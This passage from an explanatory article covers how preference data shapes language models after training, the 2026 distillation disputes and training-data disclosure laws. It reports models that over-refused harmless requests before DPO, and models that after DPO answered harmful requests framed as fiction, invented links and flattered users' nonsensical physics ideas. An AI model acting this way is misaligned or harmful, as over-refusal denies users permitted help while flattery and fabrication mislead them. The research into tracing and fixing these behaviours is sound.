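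To find the cause, Goodfire represented both the behaviour and the training pairs as directions in the model's activations. The vector $b$ is the average difference between the reply after DPO and the refusal before it, and $d_i$ is the difference between the accepted and rejected answers in pair $i$. Goodfire ranked the pairs by

$$\cos(b, d_i) = \frac{b \cdot d_i}{\lVert b \rVert\,\lVert d_i \rVert}$$

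A high value means that the pair pushes the model towards the new behaviour. In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer was typically crude or mocking and the rejected one was a refusal. Goodfire then changed the data and repeated the DPO stage:

| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Fall in harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked | 63% |
| Swap accepted and rejected in those pairs | 78% |
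| Leave out the four worst of the 20 models that wrote answers | 84% |

Removing the pairs didn't lower the model's scores for school mathematics or instruction following, but swapping them slightly lowered the mathematics score. The last row supports the view that a model can itself be an ancestor, because the identity of the writer was a better guide to the fault than the ranking of individual examples.

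Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, also from Goodfire, tried to predict such changes before training, using Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct. According to *Olmo 3*, Ai2 had already adjusted these preference pairs to avoid favouring long answers, but a model can learn other unintended habits from a dataset.

Their tool was a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that splits a model's activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to something recognizable, such as a refusal or a table. They grouped similar pairs and calculated, for each group $B$ and set of related features $m$,

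$$\delta = E_{i \in B}[u_{i,m}] - E_{i \notin B}[u_{i,m}]$$

where $u_{i,m}$ measures how much more the features appear in the chosen answer than in the rejected one. Subtracting the average outside the group removes patterns common to the whole dataset. Bhalla and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 on the pairs. Their predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much different features changed ($R^2 = 0.9$). A version that looked for changes on particular kinds of prompt reached 0.58.

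The pairs taught several behaviours that nobody had asked for, which the team tried to prevent in further training runs. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes the main cases:

| What the model learned from the pairs | Result of the best fix |
|---|---|
| To answer harmful requests presented as fiction | Refusals recovered, with much of the gain in general ability kept |
| To give links on sensitive topics, nearly all of them invented | Fewer links, but still more than before DPO |
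| To praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics | No clear improvement |
| To write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish | No clear improvement |

For harmful requests, the most reliable fix was *reward shaping*, which changes the reward used in training to

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda s(x,y)$$

where $s$ measures the unwanted behaviour in answer $y$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Removing examples could only stop the model from learning more of the behaviour, while a large $\lambda$ could push it in the opposite direction. This worked fairly consistently on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

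The model before DPO also refused more harmless requests, so it isn't an ideal standard. Some of the apparent loss of safety is therefore a general decline in refusals, part of which users would welcome.

The fan fiction shows the limits of tracing a behaviour through one dataset. Bhalla and colleagues removed the matching preference pairs, but DPO still strengthened the behaviour. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the supervised fine-tuning data. The preference pairs had apparently amplified a behaviour the model had already learned.

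*How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) reports a similar pattern for brands. It compares the brands a model favours when asked to name one with those it favours when asked for a recommendation. The difference was already present in every base model, and DPO increased it in all three open training pipelines tested.

Goodfire sells software based on this method, so it has an interest in showing that the method works. But others can check the results, because Ai2 publishes the pairs, the intermediate models and the training recipes. Ai2 quotes the Goodfire researcher Leon Bergen as saying that his team "didn't have to guess" which part of the process had caused an effect.

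### Licences that get lost

A dataset's licence should carry over to any dataset built from it, but builders often lose track of it. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group, audited more than 1,800 text datasets and published the results in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the datasets had no stated licence, and more than half of the stated licences were wrong. By going back to the original sources, the auditors reduced the share without a known licence to about 30%. The true licences were often stricter than the ones on the hosting sites.

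Model-written data is also subject to the terms of the company whose model wrote it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both banned customers from using their models' output to build competing models. Meta's licence for Llama 2 banned using the model's output to improve other language models, but from Llama 3.1, in July 2024, Meta allowed this if the new model's name began with "Llama". DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under a licence that expressly permits distillation.

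Such terms bind the person who accepted them, but it is less clear whether they bind someone who later downloads the answers from a public dataset. After datasets have been merged several times, that person may not know which company's model wrote the answers.

### The distillation disputes of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it called distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" but said these companies had broken its terms and regional restrictions. It also argued that models distilled this way were unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards.

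Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* for the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

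US officials made similar claims about Moonshot's model Kimi K3 in July. Researchers replied that there was no evidence for the claims, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations, according to Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

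Earlier that month, after several US agencies issued a joint advisory, China's commerce ministry had called the allegations groundless (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. The exchange came shortly before planned talks between the two countries, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

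The two sides are partly arguing about different things, since Anthropic objects to how the companies obtained the answers and the ministry defends the technique. The volume of traffic is large by the standards of open datasets. For comparison, Microsoft's Orca used about six million answers. But nobody can tell from account logs how many of the exchanges entered training data or what they added to the finished models. Finding out would require access to the training data, which neither side publishes in full.

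### What developers must disclose

Two laws now require some disclosure. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, including open models, to publish a summary of their training content. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. The European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026.

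The Commission's template for the summary covers post-training as well as pretraining. A company must state whether it trained on users' conversations and on model-written data, and which commercially available models wrote that data. A company that trained on Claude's answers would therefore have to name Claude. But a company has to list a public dataset by name only if the dataset makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type, such as text, and most post-training datasets are far too small to reach that threshold.

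California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems released since 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources or owners, whether they bought or licensed it, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. The law counts fine-tuning as training. Developers must also disclose whether they used synthetic data, but they don't have to name the model that produced it.
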